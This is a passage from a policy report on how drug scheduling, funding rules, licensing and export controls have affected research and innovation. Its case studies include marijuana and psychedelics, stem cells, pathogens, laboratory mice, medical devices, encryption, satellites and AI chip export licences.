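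The DEA held a hearing in the summer on moving the remaining marijuana to Schedule III and admitted only participants who opposed the move, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing over GAO's criticism of the scheduling process, but he accepted the GAO report as evidence and allowed further briefs. He does not appear to have issued his recommendation by early December. The DEA was also contesting cannabis businesses' lawsuits over the rescheduling rules (Angell, 2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*).

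The April order helps researchers most by expanding their legal supply. A scientist registered to study marijuana can now obtain it from a state-licensed medical business without breaking federal drug law, as long as the business is also federally registered. In principle, this lets scientists test the products that patients buy.

Waiting for a supplier to be registered could still delay researchers. State-licensed businesses that applied to the DEA within 60 days of the order could keep trading while their applications were pending. But the explicit protection for researchers applies only if the supplier holds a valid federal registration at the time of the transfer, so a business may be able to sell to patients before a scientist can safely buy from it.

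Scientists also still need permission of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the special registration rules for marijuana research apply whatever schedule the drug is in, which might limit the benefit of rescheduling. Ohio State University's *Federal agencies issue final order on marijuana scheduling* (2026) told the university's researchers that their current compliance obligations still applied.

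### Barriers that rescheduling would leave

Barkholtz and Naviaux ran a small trial in Wisconsin that compared two forms of THC. They then argued, before the April order, that moving cannabis to Schedule III would not on its own remove the barriers from the FDA, ethics boards, state law and manufacturing standards.

The manufacturing standards are probably the hardest to meet. Applicants for a cannabis IND must show that the product's contents are consistent, because variation between batches would make a trial's results hard to interpret. Making and testing cannabis to this standard often costs more than $100,000. Researchers must spend much of this before they can submit a competitive application for a federal grant, since reviewers want evidence that the study is feasible. Many federal grants have a benchmark of $500,000 a year in direct costs, which has not risen in decades. Few university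 scientists can risk money on a product before they have a grant or permission, as a drug company can.

State-licensed cannabis does not automatically solve this problem, because the FDA does not require state-licensed producers to follow its manufacturing standards. A scientist may therefore be allowed to buy a product under the April order and still be unable to use it in an FDA-regulated trial. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how much the new source will help sponsors of large trials.

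State law can add further delay. Barkholtz and Naviaux describe the system in Wisconsin, which still keeps cannabis in its own Schedule I and requires special authorisation for each investigator and site. Approval can take months, and a change to the protocol or product requires a new approval. Other states may be less strict, but a trial with sites in several states may need approval under more than one such system.

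As with psychedelics, most of these requirements do not depend on the federal schedule. But cannabis researchers have unusual difficulty meeting the FDA's standards, because the plant varies and the businesses that know how to produce it developed outside the federal system.

### What the monopoly prevented and what it left alone

Having only one legal supplier did not stop cannabis research overall. PubMed listed 23,000 papers on cannabis by 2016, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Want the Smoke to Clear on Medical Marijuana Research* (2016), and the publication counts discussed earlier show that the field kept growing. But the single-source rule applied to studies in which people consumed marijuana, not to surveys or studies of hospital records.

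Laboratory scientists could use purified THC, but they still needed the DEA's permission. Chuanhai Cao, a neuroscientist at the University of South Florida, planned to test THC in 12-month-old mice bred to develop signs of Alzheimer's disease. The paperwork took three extra months, during which some of the mice died and the rest became too old to provide useful data. Repeating the experiment with newborn mice would take at least another year, so a three-month wait can delay research by much longer. This delay came from drug control in general and would have happened with any number of cannabis farms.

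The monopoly mainly affected research that gave people the plant. Small studies of intoxication, abuse and safety could use Mississippi's cannabis if it came in a suitable strength, but studies of stronger products could not, and late-stage trials of an American-grown medicine had almost no legal route. Some researchers worked around this by studying people who brought their own cannabis. Barkholtz and Naviaux describe similar sessions for training police, in which volunteers use their own supply before officers try to detect impairment. These sessions are realistic, but they can't replace controlled trials because everyone takes a different product.

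Funding also favoured research on harm. The National Institutes of Health spent $1.4 billion on marijuana research from 2008 to 2014, but only $297 million of it went to possible medical uses. Most of the rest paid for studies of abuse and addiction. A second farm would not have changed those priorities, so we can't attribute all the missing medical trials to Mississippi's monopoly. The supply rules were probably most restrictive for researchers with outside money, such as Sisley, and for companies that wanted a product they could sell.

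The shortage of trials made it harder to change the drug's schedule. The legal scholar Robert Mikos argues that the DEA kept marijuana in Schedule I for lack of controlled trials, which Schedule I itself made harder to run. Vanderbilt Law School's *While Marijuana Will Soon be Rescheduled* describes how the health department got around the lack of trials in 2023 by accepting as evidence the experience of more than 30,000 health professionals who had recommended cannabis to patients under state law. Its assessment of the drug's dangers also drew heavily on national surveys, poison-centre reports and hospital data, which researchers could collect without buying cannabis from Mississippi.

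## Research fields where the rules changed on a known date

Nobody has published the natural experiment needed to measure how scheduling affects drug research, but scholars have studied sudden rule changes in other fields. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Congress tightened security around dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. Academics gained easier access to patented laboratory mice in the late 1990s, and since 1980 the FDA has moved some types of medical device into less demanding classes. These studies suggest that friction most affects newcomers and institutions with little money of their own. The stem cell case also shows that a field can recover most of its pace within about six years while the restriction is still in force.

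### What a fair comparison requires

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. The earlier example used it to compare a newly controlled drug with an uncontrolled one, before and after the change. If the rule applies in only one country, a further comparison with other countries helps to separate the rule's effect from worldwide trends.

In a study of this kind, a "decline" means that output was lower than expected, and the number of papers may still have grown. Suppose that after a rule change, American papers in a restricted field double while foreign papers quadruple. American output has halved relative to foreign output. In an unrestricted field, American papers triple while foreign papers quadruple, a relative decline of a quarter that the rule did not cause. Dividing the first ratio by the second (0.5 / 0.75) gives 0.67, so the rule left American output in the restricted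 field a third below its expected level, even though the number of papers doubled.

Economists judge whether the two fields would have followed the same trend without the rule change by checking whether they did so before it, which requires several years of earlier data.

The change should also come as a surprise. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. Where manufacturers had petitioned for the move, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than double the increase after moves the FDA initiated itself. Firms presumably petitioned for devices they already planned to develop. Rogers left these cases out of the main analysis because including them would have overstated the effect of the lighter rules.

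Two other conditions are harder to meet. Scientists must not move from the restricted field into the comparison field, because that would exaggerate the loss, and nothing else may affect only the restricted field when the rules change. The pathogen rules are far from meeting the second condition, because the anthrax attacks of 2001 brought new money as well as new rules.

### American stem cell research after August 2001

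James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but they come from embryos, and federal law barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) worked around this law by inviting proposals to study existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing. The Bush administration put the proposals on hold. In August 2001 it allowed federal grants for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones.

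Scientists could still do any research they wanted with private or state money. The decision also released the first federal grants for this research, so it was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected. But most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much American work built on the early discoveries. They started with 16 key papers that the NIH had listed just before the decision, and counted the later papers that cited them, by country. Their comparison group was the work that cited 51 key papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American teams had pioneered both subjects in 1998, both spread abroad at similar rates until 2001, and laboratories did not switch between them. The gaps below are relative to foreign stem cell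 research, after allowing for the American share of work on RNA interference:

| Period | American stem cell output compared with its expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

American output was lowest in 2003, at 40% of the expected level. It rose to between 66% and 74% in 2004 and 2006, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. If expected output had been equal in all seven years, the gaps would add up to almost three years of American output.

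American scientists had regained their pace by 2007, but the restriction lasted until March 2009, so they had adapted to the rule rather than caught up after it ended. There is no sign in the figures that they also made up for the papers missing from earlier years, which would have required output above the expected level.

The percentages make the size of the initial drop look more certain than it is. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a decision in August 2001 could hardly have halved that year's output. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, which would explain a shortage of papers in late 2001 better than one in the spring. The field was also so young that they had only about three years of earlier data to check that American and foreign work had been moving together.

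Furman and colleagues also used other stem cell research, on adult or animal cells, as the comparison group. By that measure, American work on human embryonic cells was significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because laboratories could switch between the two kinds of cell. But switching would have increased American work on the other cells and so widened the gap. The narrower gap suggests that American work on the other cells also lagged. The rule may have hampered laboratories that used both kinds, or American stem cell research may have had some wider problem.

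Foreign support for the field also complicates the estimate. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing theirs, and faster growth abroad would make American output look worse even if the rule had not reduced it. The comparison with RNA interference accounts for the general growth of foreign science, but not for extra support for stem cells in particular. There is good evidence that American research fell behind, since a comparison with ordinary papers from the same journals gave a similar result, but it is less clear how much of the gap the funding rule caused.

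### Private money and the recovery

Output at the 25 leading American research universities averaged about 33% below the expected level, compared with 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others had recovered only partly by 2007.

Furman and colleagues attribute the difference to access to private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that began awarding grants the next year and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. States also promised money, but their first grants arrived in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Nationally, private funding for this research appears to have roughly matched federal funding in the years after the decision.

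Donors had to pay for extra facilities as well as experiments, because a laboratory that worked on unapproved cell lines and also held federal grants had to keep the two operations physically and organisationally separate. Several Harvard scientists ran second laboratories for this reason. This requirement probably explains part of the delay before the recovery, and it shows that a funding rule can create some of the same overheads as a licence.

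American scientists could also continue by working with foreign partners. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind in 2001, but there was no measurable effect on them afterwards, whereas papers by Americans alone fell further behind. Scientists with contacts abroad could draw on better funding and on cell lines that federal grants did not cover.

A licensing requirement would have blocked the route that Harvard took. A funding rule removes one source of money and leaves the research open to anyone who can find another, whereas a licensing requirement applies whoever pays. A donor's money can help a laboratory meet that requirement but cannot exempt it. The recovery of stem cell research is therefore weak evidence that a field that requires licences would recover as fast. The psychedelic revival, in which donors paid for research that still needed a DEA registration,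 took decades.

### Anthrax and Ebola research under licence

The American pathogen rules are much closer to a licence. From 1997 laboratories had to register with the government if they shipped or received any of a few dozen listed pathogens and toxins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended registration to anyone who possessed a listed agent. It also barred some groups from access to the agents, such as people under indictment for serious crimes, and required the Attorney General to check everyone who had access. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

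Morse (2015) reviews the effects of these rules in *Pathogen Security*. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the framework for the original rule, and so had a stake in the answer, but reports the critics' figures in detail. The most systematic figures come from Dias and colleagues, who tracked publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. They excluded papers that needed no access to a pathogen, such as reviews.

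The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2002, and so did research funding. But each paper cost more:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the price of research had risen by "maybe a factor of 5 for anthrax" and 2 for Ebola. Those multiples include a rise that also affected *Klebsiella* research. Dividing by 1.5 to remove it leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold in the cost of an anthrax paper and about 1.5-fold in that of an Ebola paper.

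Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the cost of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. A surge of money would also temporarily reduce papers per dollar under any rules, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. Both pathogens came under the same registration system, yet the increase was far larger for anthrax, which probably attracted more of the hurried spending because it had been the weapon in the attacks.

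Some of the extra cost was clearly real. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers who worked with listed agents said they had spent research money on the security upgrades the rules required. More than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. Scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived but had become slower and more tedious, mainly because of limits on sending organisms and access to laboratories.

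New scientists entered the field after 2002, even after allowing for funding, and more institutions took part. But many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. The averages for the years after 2002 don't show whether costs fell again as laboratories got used to the rules, so they can't confirm the recovery seen in stem cells.

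Some losses may be permanent, because a laboratory that regains its funding can resume its experiments but cannot always replace a destroyed strain. Critics of the rules have suggested that curators destroyed many collections of microbes instead of registering them. Nobody has counted these collections, and some might have closed anyway for lack of money.

The stem cell and pathogen cases suggest that funding affected the volume of research more than permission did. American stem cell output fell behind when the government withheld funding, even though it required no licence. Pathogen output rose when the government imposed a licence but also greatly increased funding. Taxpayers covered the cost of the pathogen rules, so that cost would not show up in a count of papers.

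### Mice, medical devices and the first to try

Neither study provides much evidence about whether friction suppresses new ideas. Furman and colleagues counted papers that built on discoveries from before the restriction, so a laboratory that invented an entirely different way of making stem cells might not appear in their data. This matters because the funding rule targeted new cell lines.

Research on mice provides a better test. DuPont, a chemical company, held strong patent rights over mice bred to develop cancer. In the late 1990s, NIH agreements made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked individual mice to the papers that first described them. It then compared how later research using the mice covered by the agreements changed after access became easier with how research using other engineered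 mice changed over the same period.

Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of directions rather than doing more work on established questions. New researchers also entered the field. Murray and colleagues found no decline in the number of new mice created, though patent holders might argue that easier access removes the reason to create them.

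A patent holder, not a regulator, imposed these restrictions, but a scientist negotiating for a mouse faces much the same cost and delay as one applying for a drug. Some mouse researchers had ignored DuPont's terms, and those with more resources did most to resist them, so the restriction was looser in practice than on paper. One that researchers could not evade might have suppressed more new work. The study also measured the effect of easing access. Tightening access could have a smaller effect, because laboratories that already have their mice and methods may carry on.

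The economist Ariel Dora Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined more than three decades of approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device spent 7.2 months (about 34%) longer in the approval process than those that followed, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite pattern, with early entrants at an advantage.

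The approval delay can affect which firms become pioneers. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern estimated that the delay cost a pioneer more than 7% of a product's expected lifetime revenue. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small firms might also avoid pioneering because the research itself is expensive, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

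Stern attributes the longer wait mainly to uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wants, not to the novelty of the technology. Companies first submitted drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in 2002. The FDA did not publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, by which time it had approved four. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* reports that, across nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the agency published such guidance. FDA reviewers had also gained experience by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, clear instructions appear to be an easy way to reduce delays, which makes the missing rules under the HALT Fentanyl Act look like a more serious problem.

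Rogers's study of devices is newer than Stern's comparison of pioneers with followers and has a stronger design. The FDA puts devices in three classes. Class III generally requires clinical evidence, while Class II usually requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I devices need only a registered manufacturing site. In an industry survey, companies put the average cost of the FDA process at $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

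Rogers studied reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and compared the affected devices with several groups: devices with similar characteristics, devices that the FDA reclassified later, and devices that resembled the affected ones. The results were similar with each comparison group, and the groups had not been diverging before the reclassifications.

When devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%. Later inventors cited the new patents more often, and investors valued them more highly, so the increase was not just in trivial filings. The number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose sevenfold. Removing moderate requirements had a far smaller effect than removing the heaviest ones. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the effect on patents was much smaller, and first-time entry rose by 72%.

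Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms, which fits the uneven recovery in stem cells and the difficulties small institutions have with DEA registrations. Rogers also found no sign that moving one type of device to a different class raised or lowered innovation in similar types. This makes it less likely that inventors had merely switched products.

The extra innovation did not appear to make patients less safe. Serious adverse events rose after moves to Class II, but the rise was not statistically significant, and they fell after moves to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits. Companies that no longer needed FDA clearance could no longer use it as a legal defence, so they had more reason to prevent injuries.

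All the devices were established products whose risks the FDA already understood well enough to consider lighter rules. The gains were improvements to existing technology, such as better soft contact lenses, not radically new devices. The mouse case is the only one of these in which scholars directly compared new directions of research with established ones. Stern's evidence points the same way, but it shows only that pioneers wait longer and doesn't measure how many potential pioneers gave up.

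## Where restricted work went

Some American stem cell scientists got around the 2001 funding rule by working with foreign partners. Researchers in other fields could also move abroad, change subject or leave regulated institutions. Other countries replaced little of the psychedelic research lost in America, but foreign firms replaced some of the encryption software and satellites that American export rules kept from foreign customers, in one case within about four years.

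### What would prove displacement

Finding similar work in another country does not prove displacement, because that work might have happened anyway. The proof would be extra growth elsewhere, measured against the work lost at home:

displaced share = (actual − expected work elsewhere) / (expected − actual work at home)

To estimate how much restricted work moved abroad, we have to compare foreign output with what it would have been without the rule. Suppose a rule cuts a country's output from an expected 100 papers a year to 60, while foreign output rises from 50 to 80. If foreign output would have reached 70 anyway, only ten of the 40 missing papers moved abroad, or a quarter. Counting the whole foreign increase would put the share at three quarters. The share is negative if foreign output ends up lower than it would have been without the rule. This could have happened when Sandoz stopped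 distributing LSD worldwide in 1966, because foreign researchers lost their supplier too.

The same test applies to a substitute subject, but research on the substitute may be growing for unrelated reasons, so it helps to know whether the same scientists switched to it. Work outside regulated institutions is the hardest to trace, and much of it is not research. Nutt cites an estimate that over 30,000 people in Britain were using cannabis medically and illegally, but people who treat themselves rarely produce publishable data.

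### Psychedelics and cannabis abroad

The worldwide count of psychedelic research by Solmi and colleagues fell after the early 1970s and stayed low until 1990. Some research may have moved abroad when American trials ended, but not enough to replace what was lost.

The national figures are less informative because they are totals for the whole period and can't show whether work moved between countries. The United States produced 35% of the papers, Britain 9% and Germany 7%. Lebrero-Tatay and colleagues found unexpected regional differences in research on 15 drugs and suggested that culture and politics might explain them.

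Switzerland came closest to being a refuge. It let five therapists treat patients with LSD and MDMA from 1988 to 1993, as Liechti, Gasser and colleagues recount in *Implementing psychedelic-assisted therapy* (2025). *Why Psychiatry Needs 3,4-Methylenedioxymethamphetamine* reports that they treated more than 100 patients, who averaged eight drug sessions each. The therapists wanted to run a more rigorous study next, but the authorities closed the project as recreational use of ecstasy grew.

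This was mainly treatment, and so is the programme that replaced it in 2014. Swiss officials issued 723 authorisations in 2024, each for one patient and one drug. Oehen and Gasser (2022), in *Using a MDMA- and LSD-Group Therapy Model in Clinical Practice in Switzerland*, explain that doctors may not use these authorisations for research, because that would bypass normal drug development. Only Swiss residents qualify, and the two psychiatrists turned away requests from abroad.

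Switzerland hosts many clinical trials of psychedelics relative to its population. In *Landscape analysis of pre-registered clinical trials involving classical psychedelics*, Uyar, Forbrich and colleagues (2025) found 241 trials in an American registry by November 2024. Of these, 115 had a site in the United States and 37 had one in Switzerland, about twelve times as many per person as in the United States. University Hospital Basel sponsored 23, one more than Johns Hopkins University.

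The American group MAPS sponsored the small Swiss trials of MDMA and LSD that preceded the 2014 programme, though it was also funding MDMA research at home. But four fifths of the registered trials date from 2020 or later, when American research was growing too. Switzerland also had its own tradition in the field, going back to 1943, when a Sandoz chemist discovered LSD's effects there. Switzerland's lead in trials per person therefore doesn't show how many trials would otherwise have taken place in America.

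If anything, psychedelic trials have since become more concentrated in the United States. *Ethnoracial inclusion in clinical trials of psychedelics* covers 39 studies. Of the 16 published before 2018, 7 took place mainly in the United States, compared with 18 of the 23 published since. The sample is small, but the increase is hard to reconcile with research still moving abroad to avoid Schedule I restrictions.

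Israel is an obvious place to look for cannabis research displaced from the United States, but the chemists Yechiel Gaoni and Raphael Mechoulam had already identified THC there in 1964, six years before Schedule I existed. Israeli research after 1970 could count as displaced American work only if it grew faster than this head start explains.

Britain is a more convincing case, because the company behind Epidiolex could grow its own cannabis there and sell the finished medicine in the United States. But Nutt reports that uncertainty over licensing in Britain held up Sativex, a cannabis mouth spray. An American firm might have developed something like Epidiolex if it could have grown the plants, but that is a guess about one product.

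### How the treaties limited the choice of country

A scientist who wants to escape a national rule has to move to a country with a looser one. The amended 1961 treaty has 186 parties, according to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* status list, and the 1971 treaty has almost as many. Members of the 1971 treaty must require special licences for drugs such as LSD, so scientists who move their laboratories abroad usually have to apply for similar permits there.

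*The global political economy of scheduling* (McAllister, 2004) describes how decades of international debate over scheduling influenced the US Controlled Substances Act, and how scheduling decisions affected later treaty negotiations.

However, some countries stayed outside the 1971 treaty for years after it took effect in August 1976. It entered into force for the Netherlands in December 1993, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, and for Switzerland in July 1996, according to the Swiss edition of the United Nations' *Übereinkommen über psychotrope Stoffe* (1971). These two wealthy countries with strong universities had no obligations under the treaty for most of the quiet period in psychedelic research, yet the world total did not recover.

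Switzerland also closed its first programme three years before the treaty took effect there and opened a larger one 18 years after it did, so national policy clearly mattered more there than treaty membership. The treaties probably made it harder to find a country where the work could move, but money, reputation and the supply of drugs would have limited relocation anyway.

Treaty members still have some choice. Nutt argues that a government could comply with the treaties and still move the most restricted drugs to its own second schedule, so that ordinary hospitals and universities could hold them. Article 7 of the 1971 treaty would presumably still require a special licence for LSD or psilocybin. A country could issue that licence quickly and cheaply, but it could not waive it.

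### Compounds that governments had not yet banned

Switching to a legal drug can be easier than moving the work to another country. After governments restricted LSD, some therapists looked for other drugs to use in psychotherapy. One of these therapists, Leo Zeff, began using MDMA in his practice while it was still legal. *A Review of 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)-Assisted Psychotherapy* describes MDMA as gentler and shorter-acting than LSD, which made it easier to manage in a clinic.

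This is good evidence of displacement, because some of the same people switched drugs and the restrictions gave them a reason to. But most of the work they moved was treatment. Within about six years of LSD's scheduling, therapists had found a substitute to use in their practices, but they had not replaced the controlled trials.

Ketamine stayed available and its literature grew, but that growth seems to have come mainly from the drug's own medical uses. Solmi and colleagues trace two largely separate lines of research. One runs from LSD through MDMA to psilocybin. The other starts with ketamine as an anaesthetic and leads through models of schizophrenia to the treatment of depression. Few ketamine papers can therefore stand in for missing work on LSD.

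Switching to a substitute compound also protects researchers only temporarily, as Britain's class-wide bans showed. Nutt describes a Maryland bill that would have gone further by outlawing any compound that binds to any cannabinoid receptor, however weakly. A company choosing a research programme has to consider the chance that its compound will become illegal before reaching the market.

### Encryption under export control

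Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States required software companies to get special permission to export strong encryption. Web browsers for export had 40-bit keys, while the best products used 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.

Researchers began counting foreign encryption products in 1993. By December 1997 they had found 656, along with 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the foreign count to 805, from 35 countries. At least 167 of these products used strong encryption. The team had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

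The Commerce Department had instead judged American encryption superior on the whole, in a report quoted by the Cato Institute, which opposed the controls. The report relied on a classified survey of 28 products, and officials blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public version. Hoffman's team also had a stake, since Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of its study.

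Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, credit the 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues with showing that the controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". The 1999 survey shows that foreign buyers had many alternatives, but not how many they would have had without the controls, and demand was growing everywhere with the internet. Hoffman and colleagues also did not update the American count, so they can't show whether foreign products were multiplying faster than American ones. Some of the increase in the foreign count came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six when the team discovered a single company.

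The German company Brokat is better evidence than the totals. German banks could not get strong encryption in the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported, so they bought it from Brokat. Founded in 1994, the company had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market by 1998, according to a report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the export rule had also helped a foreign firm enter a much larger business. Another European company, Baltimore Technologies, sold software that added 128-bit protection to American browsers with weak encryption.

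Some of the lost work did not go abroad. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of their general software. If a firm sold one weak version everywhere to save the cost of making two, its American customers lost protection that foreign rivals did not necessarily replace.

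The United States loosened its export rules in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before sale and report exports afterwards, and the government kept a licensing process for sales to foreign governments and armed forces.

### Satellites and the disputed market share

In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. Two American manufacturers had allegedly helped China to find out why its rockets failed. Critics of the change usually point to the American share of the world satellite market. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, from The Space Review, from Breaking Defense, and from Hoffner (2020),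 in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, who quotes a government study in order to dispute it:

| Source | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75% (most of the 1990s) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (2008) |

All four show a large fall, but they differ on its size by up to 20 percentage points. A falling share is also a poor measure of how much business moved. World revenue from making satellites dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000). If the American share fell from 65% to 45% while revenue fell from $11.8 billion to $10 billion, American firms would have lost about $3.2 billion and foreign firms would have gained about $1.4 billion, so more than half of the lost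 American revenue would not have gone to foreign firms.

Hoffner also disputes the timing. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the early decline involved satellites that customers had ordered before the law changed. The dot-com crash also bankrupted several American satellite operators. The American share reached 69% in 2013, when ITAR still applied. Two years earlier, the trade lobbyist William Reinsch had called the lost share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

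The recovery refutes Reinsch's prediction, at least by this measure, but the share might have been even higher without the rules. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. An industry association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, roughly $2 billion a year. Both figures rely on an industry that wanted looser rules, yet the annual losses differ by a factor of about three.

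Chinese customers provide the clearest evidence of displacement. After the rules changed, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to them and chose European ones instead, according to The Space Review. The French company Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket put the first one into orbit in 2005. For these buyers, though, the American rules were close to a ban, so their response is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary licensing delays.

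US investigators found that the best-selling ITAR-free model contained American parts whose suppliers had not obtained export licences. By 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the whole range.

Few American firms moved work abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security later surveyed 3,780 organisations. According to Hoffner, 23 said that export rules had led them to move production or research out of the country, and 223 said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products. Work moved mainly because customers switched to foreign suppliers, so a survey of American laboratories would have missed most of the shift.

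### When work could move

None of these studies calculates what share of the restricted work moved elsewhere, so comparisons between the cases are rough. Foreign replacements came fastest in encryption, where Brokat took about four years to win half its market. The first ITAR-free satellite took six years to reach orbit. Clinical trials of LSD and psilocybin, by contrast, stopped in the mid-1970s and did not resume until around 2000.

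Encryption work moved abroad quickly largely because the knowledge was portable. Source code for strong methods was free to download, and a programmer in Stuttgart needed no permission from Washington to use it. Psychedelic therapists could take their skills abroad, but not, legally, the drug. Satellite makers fell in between, because Europe had experienced manufacturers but they still bought American components. Chinese AI developers are in a similar position when they can use published methods but need foreign chips.

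Demand mattered as much as skill. German banks and Chinese satellite operators had money to spend and wanted a product immediately. LSD had no comparable customer after Sandoz lost interest, and by the mid-1970s public funders had too. Epidiolex had a large potential market in the country where the rules had made it hard to develop.

Export rules also leave foreign firms free to sell their own products unless their governments adopt similar controls. In 1996, all the major encryption-producing countries controlled exports to some extent, but some were stricter than others. Drug treaties apply similar restrictions to researchers in nearly every country, which removes much of the advantage of moving abroad.

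Even the successful moves provide little evidence about frontier research. Of the 167 or more foreign products with strong encryption, at least 123 used Triple DES, a strengthened form of an American government standard. Their makers could take customers from American firms without inventing a new cipher.

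## Licences for AI chips since 2022

From October 2022 the United States presumed that it would refuse licences to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, which this report counts as prohibition. Buyers in most other countries either needed no licence or usually got one, which counts as friction at most. By most estimates the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months, but nobody has shown how much of that gap the controls caused. Licences for other buyers have become slower to get, and nobody has measured the effect on their research.

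### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. A chip counted as advanced only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, therefore sold versions with slower connections to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips.

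A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It also required licences to export chips to more than 40 other countries from which they might reach China, though officials generally presumed approval of these licences.

The bureau approved 85% of the nearly 38,000 applications it processed in fiscal year 2023, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Those applications covered all goods, including firearms and drilling equipment, so the approval rate for AI chips alone could be quite different.

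### A worldwide rule that nobody had to follow

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It put countries in three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced refusal. Everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland, fell into a middle tier, with each country capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. The rule also restricted exports of the most capable AI models.

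The cap would not have affected most university laboratories, because orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards it. But a company planning to compete at the frontier would have needed far more chips than that. By then the American developer xAI had about 100,000 H100s at a single site, twice the three-year allowance of a middle-tier country. Companies could apply for larger allowances if they met security standards.

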